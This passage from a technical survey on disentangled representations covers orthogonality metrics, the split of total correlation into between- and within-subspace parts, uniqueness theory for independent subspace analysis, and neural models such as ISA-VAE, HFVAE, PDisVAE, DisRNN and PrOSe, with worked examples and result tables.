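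Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, propose a score that such rotations don't change. For each factor, they train a chain of linear maps that removes one dimension of the code at a time, and a neural network at each stage that predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. The maps are trained to remove the least useful direction first. The increase in prediction error at each step measures the importance of the removed direction. This gives each factor a set of perpendicular unit vectors with importance weights that add up to 1.

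Suppose one factor has vectors u_l with weights α_l, and another has vectors v_m with weights β_m. Their importance-weighted orthogonality is

IWO = 1 − Σ_l Σ_m √(α_l β_m) (u_l · v_m)².

The score is 1 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 0 if the factors use the same directions with the same weights. Two factors that each use one direction score 0.5 if those directions are 45 degrees apart. In the four-axis example, every pair of factors scores 1, and rotating the whole code leaves the scores unchanged because all the vectors turn together. A companion score, importance-weighted rank, applies the completeness formula to these weights. Like completeness, it penalises factors that need several dimensions, but it does not penalise misalignment with the axes.

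In one test, Geyer and colleagues built ten-dimensional codes in which each of five factors had two dimensions of its own, and then rotated the codes at random:

| Score | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| DCI completeness | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Importance-weighted orthogonality | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Importance-weighted rank | 0.69 | 0.69 |

However, the score depends on the ordinary dot product. If a code stores two factors as (a, b), replacing it with (a + b, b) lowers orthogonality from 1 to 0.5, even though a single linear layer could undo the change.

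Geyer and colleagues also asked which scores predict how useful a code is. They trained 2,160 models, using the six VAE methods from Locatello and colleagues' experiment on six datasets, with six penalty strengths and ten seeds each. Three kinds of predictor then had to recover the factors from the codes. These are the correlations between each score and the predictors' performance, averaged over the datasets:

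| Score | Random forest | Logistic regression | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Importance-weighted orthogonality | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Importance-weighted rank | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

A random forest splits the data on one axis at a time, so it benefits from factors that line up with the axes. Logistic regression and the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, can combine axes freely, and orthogonality was on average the best predictor of their performance. The correlations varied a lot, however. For the perceptron, orthogonality correlated negatively with performance on the coloured version of dSprites (−0.25) and among β-TCVAE models (−0.28).

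Part of orthogonality's advantage may also come from how Geyer and colleagues compute it. They spread any error their networks make in predicting a factor evenly over all dimensions as extra importance, which makes the factors' subspaces overlap more and lowers the score. Orthogonality therefore partly measures how well a neural network can recover the factors, which is close to what the downstream test measures. DCI reports this separately as informativeness, which the comparison did not include.

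## Independence between subspaces: definition, arithmetic and uniqueness

When two factors are correlated, or one factor needs several dimensions, a model can keep the dependent numbers together in one subspace and make only the subspaces independent of each other. Signal processing researchers worked out the theory of this constraint for linear mixtures. Their variation on the example of two voices and two microphones is a party where several groups talk about separate topics. Voices in the same conversation depend on each other, since people take turns and answer questions, but the conversations are independent.

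### Splitting total correlation into two parts

Divide the axes z₁, …, z_d of a code z into G groups, and let u_g be the vector of all the numbers in group g. The subspaces are independent if

p(z) = p(u₁)p(u₂)…p(u_G).

This condition does not restrict the distribution of any single u_g, so the axes inside a subspace can depend on each other in any way. If every group contains one axis, the condition is the requirement that all axes be independent. If one group contains all the axes, every code satisfies the condition.

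The matching penalty is the between-subspace total correlation,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(u₁)q(u₂)…q(u_G)) = H(u₁) + … + H(u_G) − H(z).

Li and colleagues call it "partial correlation", but in statistics that term usually means the correlation that remains between two variables after removing the linear effect of other variables.

To see how this relates to ordinary total correlation, start from the definition of the latter, then add and subtract the entropies of the subspaces:

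TC(z) = Σ_j H(z_j) − H(z)

= [Σ_g H(u_g) − H(z)] + Σ_g [Σ_{j in g} H(z_j) − H(u_g)].

The bracket on the left is the between-subspace total correlation. Each bracket on the right is the total correlation of the axes inside one subspace. Total correlation over all axes is therefore the between-subspace part plus the sum of the within-subspace parts. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2007) uses the same identity, rearranged to give the between-subspace part as the total minus the within-subspace parts.

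None of these parts can be negative, so a penalty on all axes reaches zero only if every part does. Switching to the between-subspace penalty removes exactly the within-subspace sum and keeps the rest. (A VAE that adds this penalty to its usual objective still has a weight of 1 on the within-subspace sum, because the standard Kullback–Leibler term contains the total correlation over all axes.)

Any invertible change to the two coordinates of position, such as a rotation, leaves the between-subspace part unchanged but can greatly change the within-subspace part.

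Suppose a code has four Gaussian axes that form two independent pairs, and the variables in each pair have correlation 0.8. For Gaussian variables, the between-subspace total correlation is

−½ log[det C / (det C₁ × … × det C_G)],

where C is the covariance matrix of the whole code and C_g is the part of it that belongs to subspace g. If all variances are 1, the determinant for one pair is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The total correlation inside each pair is −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Between the pairs it is zero.

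| Code | Subspaces | All axes | Between subspaces | Within subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian pairs | The two pairs | 1.02 nats | 0 | 1.02 nats |
| Two Gaussian pairs | One variable from each pair | 1.02 nats | 1.02 nats | 0 |
| Three bits: 001, 010, 100 or 111 | The first two bits; the third bit | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |

For the Gaussian code, a penalty on all axes would be 1.02 nats however the variables are grouped. The between-subspace penalty is zero if the groups match the pairs, but 1.02 nats if each group contains one variable from each pair. The between-subspace constraint therefore allows dependence only within a group.

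### Why checking pairs of axes is not enough

Two subspaces can be dependent even when each axis in one is independent of each axis in the other. Li and colleagues show this with the three-bit code in the table, whose four values are equally likely. This is the earlier example of two coins and a bit that records whether they match, in which every pair of bits is independent but any two determine the third.

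If the first two bits share a subspace and the third has its own, the between-subspace total correlation is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. All the dependence in this code is between the subspaces, and a check of single axes would not detect it.

In ordinary ICA, pairwise independence of the outputs is enough to make them all mutually independent, according to a theorem in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). The theorem assumes that the outputs are an invertible linear transformation of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. Szabó and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the sources are multidimensional, although they found that pairwise checks were a good approximation in many of their experiments.

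### From single sources to subspaces

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is the linear method for finding independent subspaces. It assumes the same model as ICA, x = Az, except that z consists of independent vectors instead of independent numbers. The method goes back to *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998). ICA determines the line along which a source moves the recordings, but not the source's scale or sign. Cardoso showed that the ICA model is unique when described by these lines, which are one-dimensional subspaces. He then extended the model to subspaces with more dimensions and applied it to electrical recordings of the heart.

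In 2000 Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied a version with subspaces of equal size to natural images. They specified in advance how the numbers inside a subspace depend on each other, so they didn't have to estimate a multidimensional density, which is difficult. A uniqueness theorem for subspaces of equal size followed in 2004, under some additional weak restrictions.

Requiring all subspaces to have the same size is a serious limitation. A code may need two dimensions for position and three for colour, and a method that assumes the wrong sizes is not guaranteed to work. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis mixed a two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional one, and three standard ICA algorithms, each run 100 times, never recovered the mixing matrix. When data can't be separated into single independent axes, an algorithm can only make the axes as independent as possible,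 and the result depends on how it measures dependence.

### Why the subspaces must be irreducible

Leaving the subspace sizes open creates a different problem, because a single subspace that contains everything trivially satisfies the constraint. Even with more than one subspace, the grouping can be ambiguous. For example, three independent voices a, b and c can be grouped as {a, b} and {c} or as {a} and {b, c}, and the subspaces are independent in both cases.

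Theis's solution is to require every subspace to be irreducible. A vector is reducible if an invertible linear transformation can split it into two independent parts, and irreducible otherwise. The three voices must then have three separate subspaces, while two voices in the same conversation may have to share one. The definition applies to any data, although some data may not split at all and so form a single subspace.

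The uniqueness theorem requires the data to have finite covariances and no independent Gaussian part. There is then only one decomposition into independent, irreducible subspaces, apart from two ambiguities:

- The order of subspaces of the same size is arbitrary.
- Any invertible linear change of coordinates is possible inside each subspace.

The data therefore determine the sizes of the subspaces, so nobody has to choose them in advance. The proof compares two decompositions of the same data and shows that each irreducible subspace in one must coincide with a subspace in the other.

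Theis gave only a short sketch of this proof. A year later, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) still described a general proof as an open question and sketched one. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) is the journal version.

The four triples of bits show why the subspaces must be jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. The triples are the corners of a tetrahedron. If a linear change could split them into independent parts, either the four points would form a parallelogram, combining two values of one part with two values of the other, or one part would be constant. In both cases the points would lie in a plane, but the corners of a tetrahedron don't, so the three bits form one irreducible subspace. As worded, Theis's definition requires "pairwise independent" subspaces, so three separate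 bits would be a second valid decomposition and the theorem would fail. The 2007 paper avoids this problem by requiring mutual independence.

Uniqueness results also exist for several related datasets. *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, describes a model in which each dataset has its own mixing matrix and a subspace in one dataset can depend on its counterparts in the others. Lahat and Jutten proved in 2019 exactly when this model is identifiable.

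### What remains unknown inside a subspace

The theorem guarantees that a method can separate position from colour, but not that it will describe position with horizontal and vertical coordinates. Rotated, stretched or slanted coordinates are equally valid. Rescaling the data to uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, as in ICA, means the coordinates can differ only by rotations and reflections. This simplifies the calculation but adds no information about which coordinates a person would choose.

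Theis tested the theorem on a ten-dimensional mixture of five sources. Three were two-dimensional, with points spread over the shapes of letters, one was a three-dimensional geometrical shape, and one was one-dimensional with a uniform distribution. From 10,000 samples, the algorithm recovered the shapes up to rotation and slanting, as the theorem predicts. However, it split one of the two-dimensional sources into two one-dimensional ones, and someone who knew the right sizes had to rejoin them.

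The mistake shows how the theorem differs from its use in practice. In a finite sample, even independent variables look slightly dependent, so the algorithm has to treat dependence below some threshold as zero. Theis found the results quite sensitive to this threshold.

### Gaussian pairs and circles

Two axes can be strongly dependent and still not need a shared subspace. For example, if a and b are the variables in one of the Gaussian pairs with correlation 0.8, replacing b with b − 0.8a makes the two coordinates uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. The total correlation inside the pair drops from 0.51 nats to zero, so the pair is reducible.

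The split is not unique. One could equally keep b and replace a with a − 0.8b, or use the sum and difference of a and b. One also cannot tell from the data that the four Gaussian axes form two pairs. After rescaling to uncorrelated axes of variance 1, every rotation of the four-dimensional space gives four independent variables, which can be grouped in any way. The example illustrates how the penalty works, but no method based on independence could recover the original pairs.

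The general theorem therefore puts all the independent Gaussian directions in one subspace and allows any invertible linear change inside it. This relies on *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis* (Theis and Kawanabe, 2006), which proves that the separation between the Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts is unique if the Gaussian part is as large as possible. Theis tested this case on mixtures of two Gaussian sources, one uniform source and one two-dimensional source. The algorithm separated the Gaussian part almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs and failed in the other.

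The hue circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, is irreducible because its coordinates stay dependent under every linear change. Such a change turns the circle into an ellipse. When one coordinate of an ellipse is at its maximum or minimum, the other has only one possible value, while in between it has two.

The total correlation between the two coordinates of points on a perfect circle is infinite, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two values for the other. The noise in a VAE's codes makes it finite, but a penalty on total correlation across all axes still discourages a circular code, whichever linear coordinates the model uses. A penalty on total correlation between subspaces does not, as long as both coordinates are in the same subspace.

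Li and colleagues use this distinction to check the subspaces a model has learned. They look for the linear transformation that minimizes the total correlation within a subspace. If the minimum is zero, the subspace should have been split in two. This happens, for instance, when the model has mixed two independent uniform variables into a slanted parallelogram. If the minimum is clearly above zero, the dimensions belong together, as in their example of a pair where one variable sets both the mean and the variance of the other.

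Irreducibility here concerns only linear changes of coordinates. If points are spread over a thick ring, for example, their radius may be independent of their angle. A nonlinear change of coordinates could then separate radius from angle, though the angle would jump after a full turn. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends irreducible subspaces to nonlinear mixtures, where recovering them requires further assumptions.

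One can also weaken independence without giving up single axes. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that sufficiently general sources can be recovered from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if they are pairwise mean independent, which means that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. The coordinates of the hue circle meet this condition, because for any value of one, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages zero. But rotating the circle leaves its distribution unchanged, so no method could recover those particular axes. The circle is therefore not sufficiently general, and the data can determine only its subspace.

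### Running ordinary ICA first

People often perform ISA by running ordinary ICA and then sorting the outputs into groups. The idea that this works is called the separation principle. Cardoso suggested it based on numerical experiments, and later studies found that this method sometimes gave better results than specialised ISA algorithms.

The identity for total correlation splits it into a between-subspace part and a within-subspace part. ICA minimises the sum of the two, while ISA requires only that the between-subspace part be zero. ICA might therefore leave some dependence between subspaces if this allows a larger reduction within them. No regrouping of its outputs would then make the subspaces independent.

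Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006), proved that this exchange cannot pay off if every source satisfies a condition on its entropy. For a source with coordinates s₁, …, s_k, the condition is

H(w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k) ≥ w₁²H(s₁) + … + w_k²H(s_k)

for all weights whose squares add up to 1. In other words, no weighted sum of the coordinates has a lower entropy than the corresponding average over the coordinates themselves.

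The proof assumes rescaled data, so that ICA only has to choose a rotation. Rotations do not change the entropy of the whole code, and minimising total correlation is then the same as minimising the summed entropies of the outputs. The argument has four steps:

1. Each output is a weighted sum of coordinates from all the sources, and the squares of its weights add up to 1.
2. Because the sources are independent of each other, a standard result, the entropy power inequality, gives the required lower bound for combining different sources.
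3. The condition on each source gives the same kind of bound for combining coordinates inside it.
4. Adding the bounds for all outputs shows that their summed entropy is at least that of the true coordinates, because the squared weights on each true coordinate also add up to 1.

The true coordinates therefore have the lowest possible ICA cost, and the only remaining step is to find the right groups. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will reach this minimum.

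The circle satisfies the condition because its coordinate has the same distribution along every direction, which makes both sides equal. The same argument covers every source whose density is constant on circles or spheres and, after rescaling, stretched versions of these sources. The condition also holds, in suitable coordinates, for two-dimensional sources that are unchanged by a quarter turn, such as points spread evenly over a plus sign. If the entropy of such a source is lowest along one direction, it is equally low along the perpendicular direction. With these two directions as coordinates, no other direction has lower entropy.

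Many sources lack this symmetry, and for them the separation principle is a heuristic. The symmetry is sufficient for the principle to hold but may not be necessary. In 2007 Szabó and colleagues wrote that which sources obey the principle was an open question, and in 2012, in *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, they still described the principle as one of the field's most fundamental conjectures.

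Experiments suggest that it holds in more cases than have been proved. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, tested mixtures of six three-dimensional shapes, ten cartoon portraits and ten letters of the alphabet, treating each picture as a two-dimensional distribution. They ran a standard ICA algorithm, then measured nonlinear correlations between its outputs. They grouped outputs whose correlation exceeded a threshold, either directly or through a chain of such correlations. The method did not require knowing the sizes of the subspaces.

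With 20,000 samples, the average error was 0.5% for the shapes and 0.75% for both kinds of picture, where 0% is perfect recovery. These results used well-chosen thresholds. For the letters, the best-performing thresholds spanned only about a factor of two, so there was limited room for error.

Theis proved a partial result for a related method, which computes a set of matrices from the data and searches for one rotation that makes them all as nearly diagonal as possible. If some rotation separates the matrices into blocks, one for each subspace, a suitable choice of axes inside the blocks gives a local minimum of the method's objective function. But the function may have other local minima, where an algorithm could end up instead. In Theis's earlier test with a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional source, two of the three ICA algorithms found the right subspaces, though none of the three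 recovered the mixing matrix.

The grouping step can fail too. Szabó and colleagues often used a greedy search, which swaps two outputs between groups whenever this reduces the measured dependence. They note that it is easy to construct cases where this search gets stuck, and that these may require a slower search over all groupings. Methods that group outputs by their pairwise dependence would fail on the three bits from the earlier example. They would put each bit in its own subspace, because each pair of bits is independent.

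## Models trained with constraints between subspaces

For linear mixtures, independent subspace analysis can separate individual sources first and group them afterwards. Neural networks mix factors nonlinearly, so most deep-learning methods fix the groups before training and impose the constraint between them through the prior, a penalty in the training objective, or a restriction on the geometry of the codes.

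### Structure in the prior

In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) argue that the prior should have whatever structure people want in the latent space, such as independent axes, clusters or sparsity. The standard Gaussian prior does not favour any axes over others.

Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, apply this approach to subspaces. They also object to strengthening the Kullback–Leibler term, as β-VAE does. In a linear example with known components, they started training from the true solution. With β = 5, the model still dropped one component and made the other two perpendicular, which they weren't in the data.

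Their model, ISA-VAE, keeps the usual diagonal Gaussian posterior but replaces the prior with

p(z) ∝ exp(−(‖u₁‖^q + … + ‖u_G‖^q)/s),

where u_g is the vector of numbers in subspace g, s sets the scale, and

‖u_g‖ = (Σ_{j in g} |z_j|^p)^(1/p).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the subspaces are independent for any p and q. The axes inside a subspace are independent only if p = q. If both are 2, the prior is Gaussian again.

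The exponents also determine which axes the prior favours. The positions in dSprites fill a square. If the code stores horizontal and vertical position on separate axes, the codes fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. If it stores position along the diagonals instead, they fill a diamond. A prior with p above 2 has squarish contours and favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates, whereas one with p below 2 favours the diagonals. Stühmer and colleagues wanted the horizontal and vertical pair for dSprites, so they selected that orientation in advance by setting q = 2.1 and p = 2.2. For a set of synthetic faces they used p = 1.9, which gave better results. Letting the model learn p separately for each subspace during training improved the results on the faces further.

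Exponents this close together allow very little dependence inside a subspace. For a two-dimensional subspace with q = 2.1 and p = 2.2, the total correlation of the prior is below 0.001 nats, compared with 0.51 nats for a Gaussian pair with correlation 0.8. The prior also imposes one particular kind of dependence, which would poorly fit a factor such as a hue circle. In practice, the main effect of ISA-VAE's prior is to break the Gaussian's rotational symmetry.

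Across 1,280 runs, Stühmer and colleagues scored disentanglement with the mutual information gap, which is higher when each factor is encoded on a single axis. With the ordinary VAE objective, ISA-VAE had a higher average gap than a VAE with a Gaussian prior. On dSprites, the competing methods reached higher gaps only in models that reconstructed the images poorly. On Cars3D, a set of car images, ISA-VAE's advantage over β-VAE shrank as β grew. These are good results for single axes, but the gap doesn't measure whether a factor that needs two dimensions got its own subspace.

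With a sufficiently flexible decoder, a subspace prior does not identify the subspaces. Stühmer and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes a prior that factorises over every axis, and that their own prior does not. However, the theorem's proof can be extended to other priors. Replacing each coordinate in turn by its rank among codes with the same earlier coordinates gives independent, evenly spread values. The remaining steps of the original proof then give a code with the same prior distribution but mixed subspaces.

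### Separate weights between and within groups

A penalty needs no particular distribution inside a subspace. Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, split the total correlation in the VAE objective into its between-subspace and within-subspace parts and give each part its own weight. They call the model a hierarchically factorised VAE, or HFVAE. With a factorised prior, the weights compare as follows with those of β-TCVAE and of PDisVAE, the later model from Li and colleagues:

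| Method | Mutual information | Between subspaces | Within subspaces | Single-axis terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | β | 1 |
| HFVAE | α | β | γ | 1 |
| PDisVAE | 1 | 1 + β | 1 | 1 |

PDisVAE's objective is therefore the special case of HFVAE with α = γ = 1, except that the two count β differently. Both papers use the same estimator. For a batch of B images out of N, it approximates the aggregated posterior at a code by giving the code's own image a weight of 1/N and each other image in the batch a weight of (N − 1)/(N(B − 1)). These weights add up to 1, as they do in the true average, while those of the β-TCVAE estimator add up to 1/N. The logarithm of the estimate is still too low on average.

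Only γ = 0 would remove the penalty on dependence within a subspace, and even then the single-axis terms would pull each coordinate towards a Gaussian. Esmaeili and colleagues used γ = 3 or 4, so their models also heavily penalised dependence within subspaces. On dSprites, HFVAE scored about the same as its competitors. Its FactorVAE score was 0.63, equal to a plain VAE's, and its DCI score was 0.39, compared with 0.41 for β-VAE.

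The separate weights were more useful when the groups were different in kind. For handwritten digits, the team gave the model one group consisting of a discrete variable with ten values and another consisting of ten continuous axes for style. Changing the thickness axis didn't change which digit was shown, whereas in a β-VAE, thickening a digit could turn it into another one. Much of this may be due to the discrete variable, which the β-VAE lacked. But the between-group weight, β, also contributed, because raising it while holding γ at 3 made the discrete variable capture the digit better.

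When the model was retrained without certain combinations, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, it could still reconstruct them. This tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors.

The HFVAE topic model for newsgroup messages reversed the weights. It had two groups of 25 topics, with β = 0.1 and γ = 4, so that topics could depend on each other across groups but not within them. It placed related topics, such as religion and Middle Eastern politics, in different groups and found the correlation between them. The usual model found no significant correlations, but it used all 50 topics, while HFVAE made real use of only 11.

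### PDisVAE

PDisVAE, which stands for partially disentangled VAE, maximises

average ELBO − β KL(q(z) ‖ q(u₁)q(u₂)…q(u_G)),

where the ELBO is the ordinary VAE objective and the penalty is the between-subspace total correlation. With one group, the model is an ordinary VAE, and with one axis per group it matches FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. The settings in between are what Li and colleagues call partial disentanglement.

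A group may have more axes than its factor needs. If position needs two axes and its group has three, the spare axis can carry only noise that matches the prior and is independent of everything else. It then adds nothing to the penalty or the Kullback–Leibler term. Li and colleagues call these spare axes dummy dimensions. They make exact group sizes less important, because one can make the groups larger than necessary and see which axes the model uses.

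One test of PDisVAE used images of sprites whose horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other. In the results table, PDisVAE had the lowest between-subspace total correlation of the methods compared, although it was the second lowest according to the accompanying text. A low value is expected because PDisVAE minimises this quantity. It shows that training worked, but doesn't by itself show that the group that encodes position encodes nothing else.

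The team also applied PDisVAE to recordings of electrical activity across the cortex of a mouse. The paper gives a reconstruction error of about 0.47 for the models with 12 latent axes, but 0.049 for 12 axes in six pairs and 0.059 for six single axes. The model with six pairs is itself one of the 12-axis models, so 0.47 is probably a misprint for 0.047. If so, reducing each pair to a single axis raised the error by about a fifth, while grouping the axes into pairs barely raised it.

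### The same penalty in a recurrent network

The fullest tests of this penalty come from a follow-up by the same team. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics*, apply it to a recurrent network that predicts the activity of many neurons from their recent activity. The network's connection matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, A and B. B compresses the activity into a few latent numbers, and A turns these back into predictions for every neuron. If the latent numbers form G groups, the connections split accordingly:

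W = A₁B₁ + … + A_G B_G.

Each term is a candidate circuit that carries one independent part of the activity. The team calls the model DisRNN.

DisRNN was tested against a known answer using the activity of 20 artificial neurons, generated from two simulated chaotic systems that had three variables each and did not interact. DisRNN was given the correct grouping, two groups of three, and every method was trained ten times. All the methods reconstructed the activity about equally well and found similar overall connections, with a correlation of about 0.85 to the true ones, but they divided up those connections differently. DisRNN recovered the two systems and their circuits most accurately, and did better than the same model with six single-axis groups.

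Running ICA on the codes of an ordinary trained network separated the axes less well than training with the penalty on single axes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity, which can produce codes that no linear change of coordinates can separate. The separation principle from the linear theory therefore seems unreliable here.

Their next dataset contained recordings of 154 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey that reached from a central point in eight directions. The team trained the models without any information about the hand, then measured how well separate groups of latent numbers matched its horizontal and vertical position:

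| Model | Match with hand position (R²) |
|---|---|
| Two axes, no independence penalty | About 0.5 |
| Two groups of one axis | About 0.65 |
| Two groups of two axes | About 0.8 |

The match was worse with four single axes than with two pairs of axes. It was also worse with two single axes and a more flexible encoder and decoder. The advantage of the pairs therefore doesn't come only from having more axes or a more powerful network.

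Independence between the hand's two coordinates cannot fully explain why the groups matched the horizontal and vertical directions much better than the diagonals. Eight evenly spaced targets on a circle make the coordinates dependent, like those of the hue circle. The targets also look the same after a turn of 45 degrees, so something in the neural activity must favour the horizontal and vertical directions. Li and colleagues suggest that motor neurons respond more to movements in those directions because of the body's symmetry. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

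Another experiment on the mouse cortex used 150 images of activity recorded while a puff of air hit the animal's left side. An ordinary recurrent network spread the response to the puff over several latent components, while a DisRNN with six pairs concentrated it in one pair. The average total correlation between subspaces was 0.110 for six pairs and 0.159 for six single axes, and within the pairs it was 0.201. The differences are in the expected direction, but 150 successive images are very few for estimating dependence in 12 dimensions.

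*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a larger comparison between representing each concept with a vector and with a single number. It examines several existing methods and concludes that vectors help with both disentanglement and compositional generalisation. It also converts β-TCVAE and FactorVAE to use vectors. The result supports using larger units, but it is less direct evidence for independence between them, because a vector can hold more information than a single number.

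### Perpendicular code vectors

Geometric methods constrain the angles between code vectors and do not need to estimate any distributions. Shukla, Bhagat and colleagues (2019), in *PrOSe*, divide the code for an image into k vectors with d numbers each and make these vectors the columns of a matrix Z. They then penalise

‖ZᵀZ − I‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of ZᵀZ − I. It is zero when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Each vector then lies on a sphere, hence the full name, product of orthogonal spheres. Shukla and colleagues argue that the natural descriptions of lighting, pose and deformation can all be fitted onto spheres. To speed up training, they also apply an update that keeps the vectors exactly perpendicular.

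This penalty differs from making the factors statistically independent or placing them in perpendicular subspaces of the whole code. The k vectors already occupy separate sets of axes, but the penalty compares them as if they lay in the same d-dimensional space, multiplying the first number of one by the first number of another, and so on. Since nothing connects those two numbers, the meaning of the angle between the vectors is unclear.

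When factors vary independently, the constraint also limits the dimensions available to each one. If every position can occur with every colour, every position vector must be perpendicular to every colour vector. The k factors then have to share d dimensions, although the code contains k × d numbers. Shukla and colleagues used eight vectors of 64 numbers for photographs of faces, so exact perpendicularity would leave each factor eight dimensions on average.

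Adding PrOSe to three existing methods raised the average precision of classifiers for facial attributes, from 80.3 to 83.0 in the best case and from 81.3 to 82.2 for FactorVAE. For images of game characters, the gains were between 3.3 and 3.7 points, but precision for the characters' skin and vests fell with all three methods. These scores mainly show that the codes contain useful information about the attributes, which they could do even if several vectors contained the same information.

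### Copies and noise can satisfy the constraint

The code vectors (a, b, 0, 0) and (0, 0, a, b) are perpendicular for all values of a and b, and they have length 1 if a² + b² = 1. Yet each vector completely determines the other. A perpendicularity penalty has the same value for this pair as for two perpendicular vectors with unrelated contents, while the total correlation of the first pair would be as large as possible.

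In *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding*, Burns, Sarna and colleagues (2021) used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image and different codes to different images. Their images showed a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, and they wanted one half of the code to represent the digit and the other half the background. They penalized the cosine of the angle between the halves, but a model could satisfy this penalty without separating the digit from the background, by making one half a rotated copy of the other or a random vector. They found evidence of such solutions in their trained models.

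The first remedy shuffles the numbers in one half before computing the cosine, so that reordering the entries of a copy no longer avoids the penalty. The second, the Hessian penalty, discourages interactions between the two halves in their effect on the training loss but allows interactions within each half. The table gives the accuracy (%) of classifiers that received only one half of the code. Each task had ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%.

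| Training | Digit, first half | Digit, second half | Background, first half | Background, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 97.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 64.5 |
| Cosine penalty | 51.2 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 42.7 |
| Cosine penalty with shuffling | 88.0 | 82.2 | 56.9 | 60.0 |
| Hessian penalty | 74.7 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 50.9 |

Shuffling kept far more information in the code but hardly separated it, since either half could still be used to predict both the digit and the background. The Hessian penalty separated the halves somewhat better but lowered accuracy. It also more reliably made each half better suited to a different task, doing so in four of five runs, compared with one of five for the cosine penalty. No unsupervised method separated the halves nearly as well as training with labels.

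Burns and colleagues also tried to minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the two halves, which should have stopped the halves from being copies of each other. They still performed almost identically on both tasks. The penalty worked directly against the contrastive loss. Zero mutual information is a sound definition of independence, but the estimate used in training was a lower bound, so reducing it didn't guarantee that the mutual information itself fell.

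In *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces*, Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn (2019) train a face-editing autoencoder with separate subspaces for the hair and background, the face, the eyebrows, the eyes and the mouth. To make the subspaces independent, they train a classifier to tell which subspace a vector came from. This method has a related weakness, because a classifier can easily tell two vectors apart even if one determines the other. Each subspace passes through its own layer before reaching the classifier, and that layer could add a constant that identifies the subspace.

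The model can still replace one person's eyes or mouth with another's while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Much of this ability probably comes from a different part of the training, which exchanges one subspace between two images and uses outlines of the facial regions to check that only the right region changes. Adding the subspace layer and the classifier together reduced the errors in mixed images, but that comparison doesn't show that independence was the reason.

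### Subspaces that do not overlap

*Disentangled Latent Spaces Facilitate Data-Driven Auxiliary Learning* (Skenderi, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2023) combines geometry with information about which images differ. Its method, Detaux, passes the code through several small networks called projectors. Each outputs a vector as long as the whole code, and a sparsity penalty encourages it to use only a few entries, which the other projectors leave at zero. The decoder receives the sum of these vectors. The subspaces are then perpendicular in the latent space itself, and training can give them different sizes.

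On its own this would still permit copies, as in the example with (a, b, 0, 0) and (0, 0, a, b). Detaux prevents them by training on pairs of images:

1. For each pair, it finds the subspace in which the two codes differ most.
2. It pushes the codes further apart in that subspace and pulls them together in all the others.
3. It trains each projector to ignore changes in the other subspaces.
4. It encourages the pairs to spread their differences over all the subspaces, so that one of them doesn't take everything.

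If two images differ only in hue and two subspaces both store the hue, step 2 removes it from one of the subspaces. Much of the disentanglement therefore comes from the image pairs, as it did for Träuble and colleagues with single axes.

Skenderi and colleagues use the subspaces to create labels for an additional training task. They reserve one subspace for the main classification task, group the images into clusters in another, and use the clusters as labels. They then train a new network on both tasks, aiming to improve its performance on the main one. For this purpose, the second subspace does not need to match a factor that a person would recognise.

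### Choosing the groups

In all of these models, someone has to decide on the number of subspaces, and usually on their sizes:

| Model | Data | Subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| ISA-VAE | dSprites | 5 with 4 axes each |
| PrOSe | Handwritten digits | 3 with 8 axes each |
| PrOSe | Faces | 8 with 64 axes each |
| Awiszus and colleagues | Faces | 512, 256, 128, 128 and 128 axes |
| DisRNN | Mouse cortex | 6 with 2 axes each |

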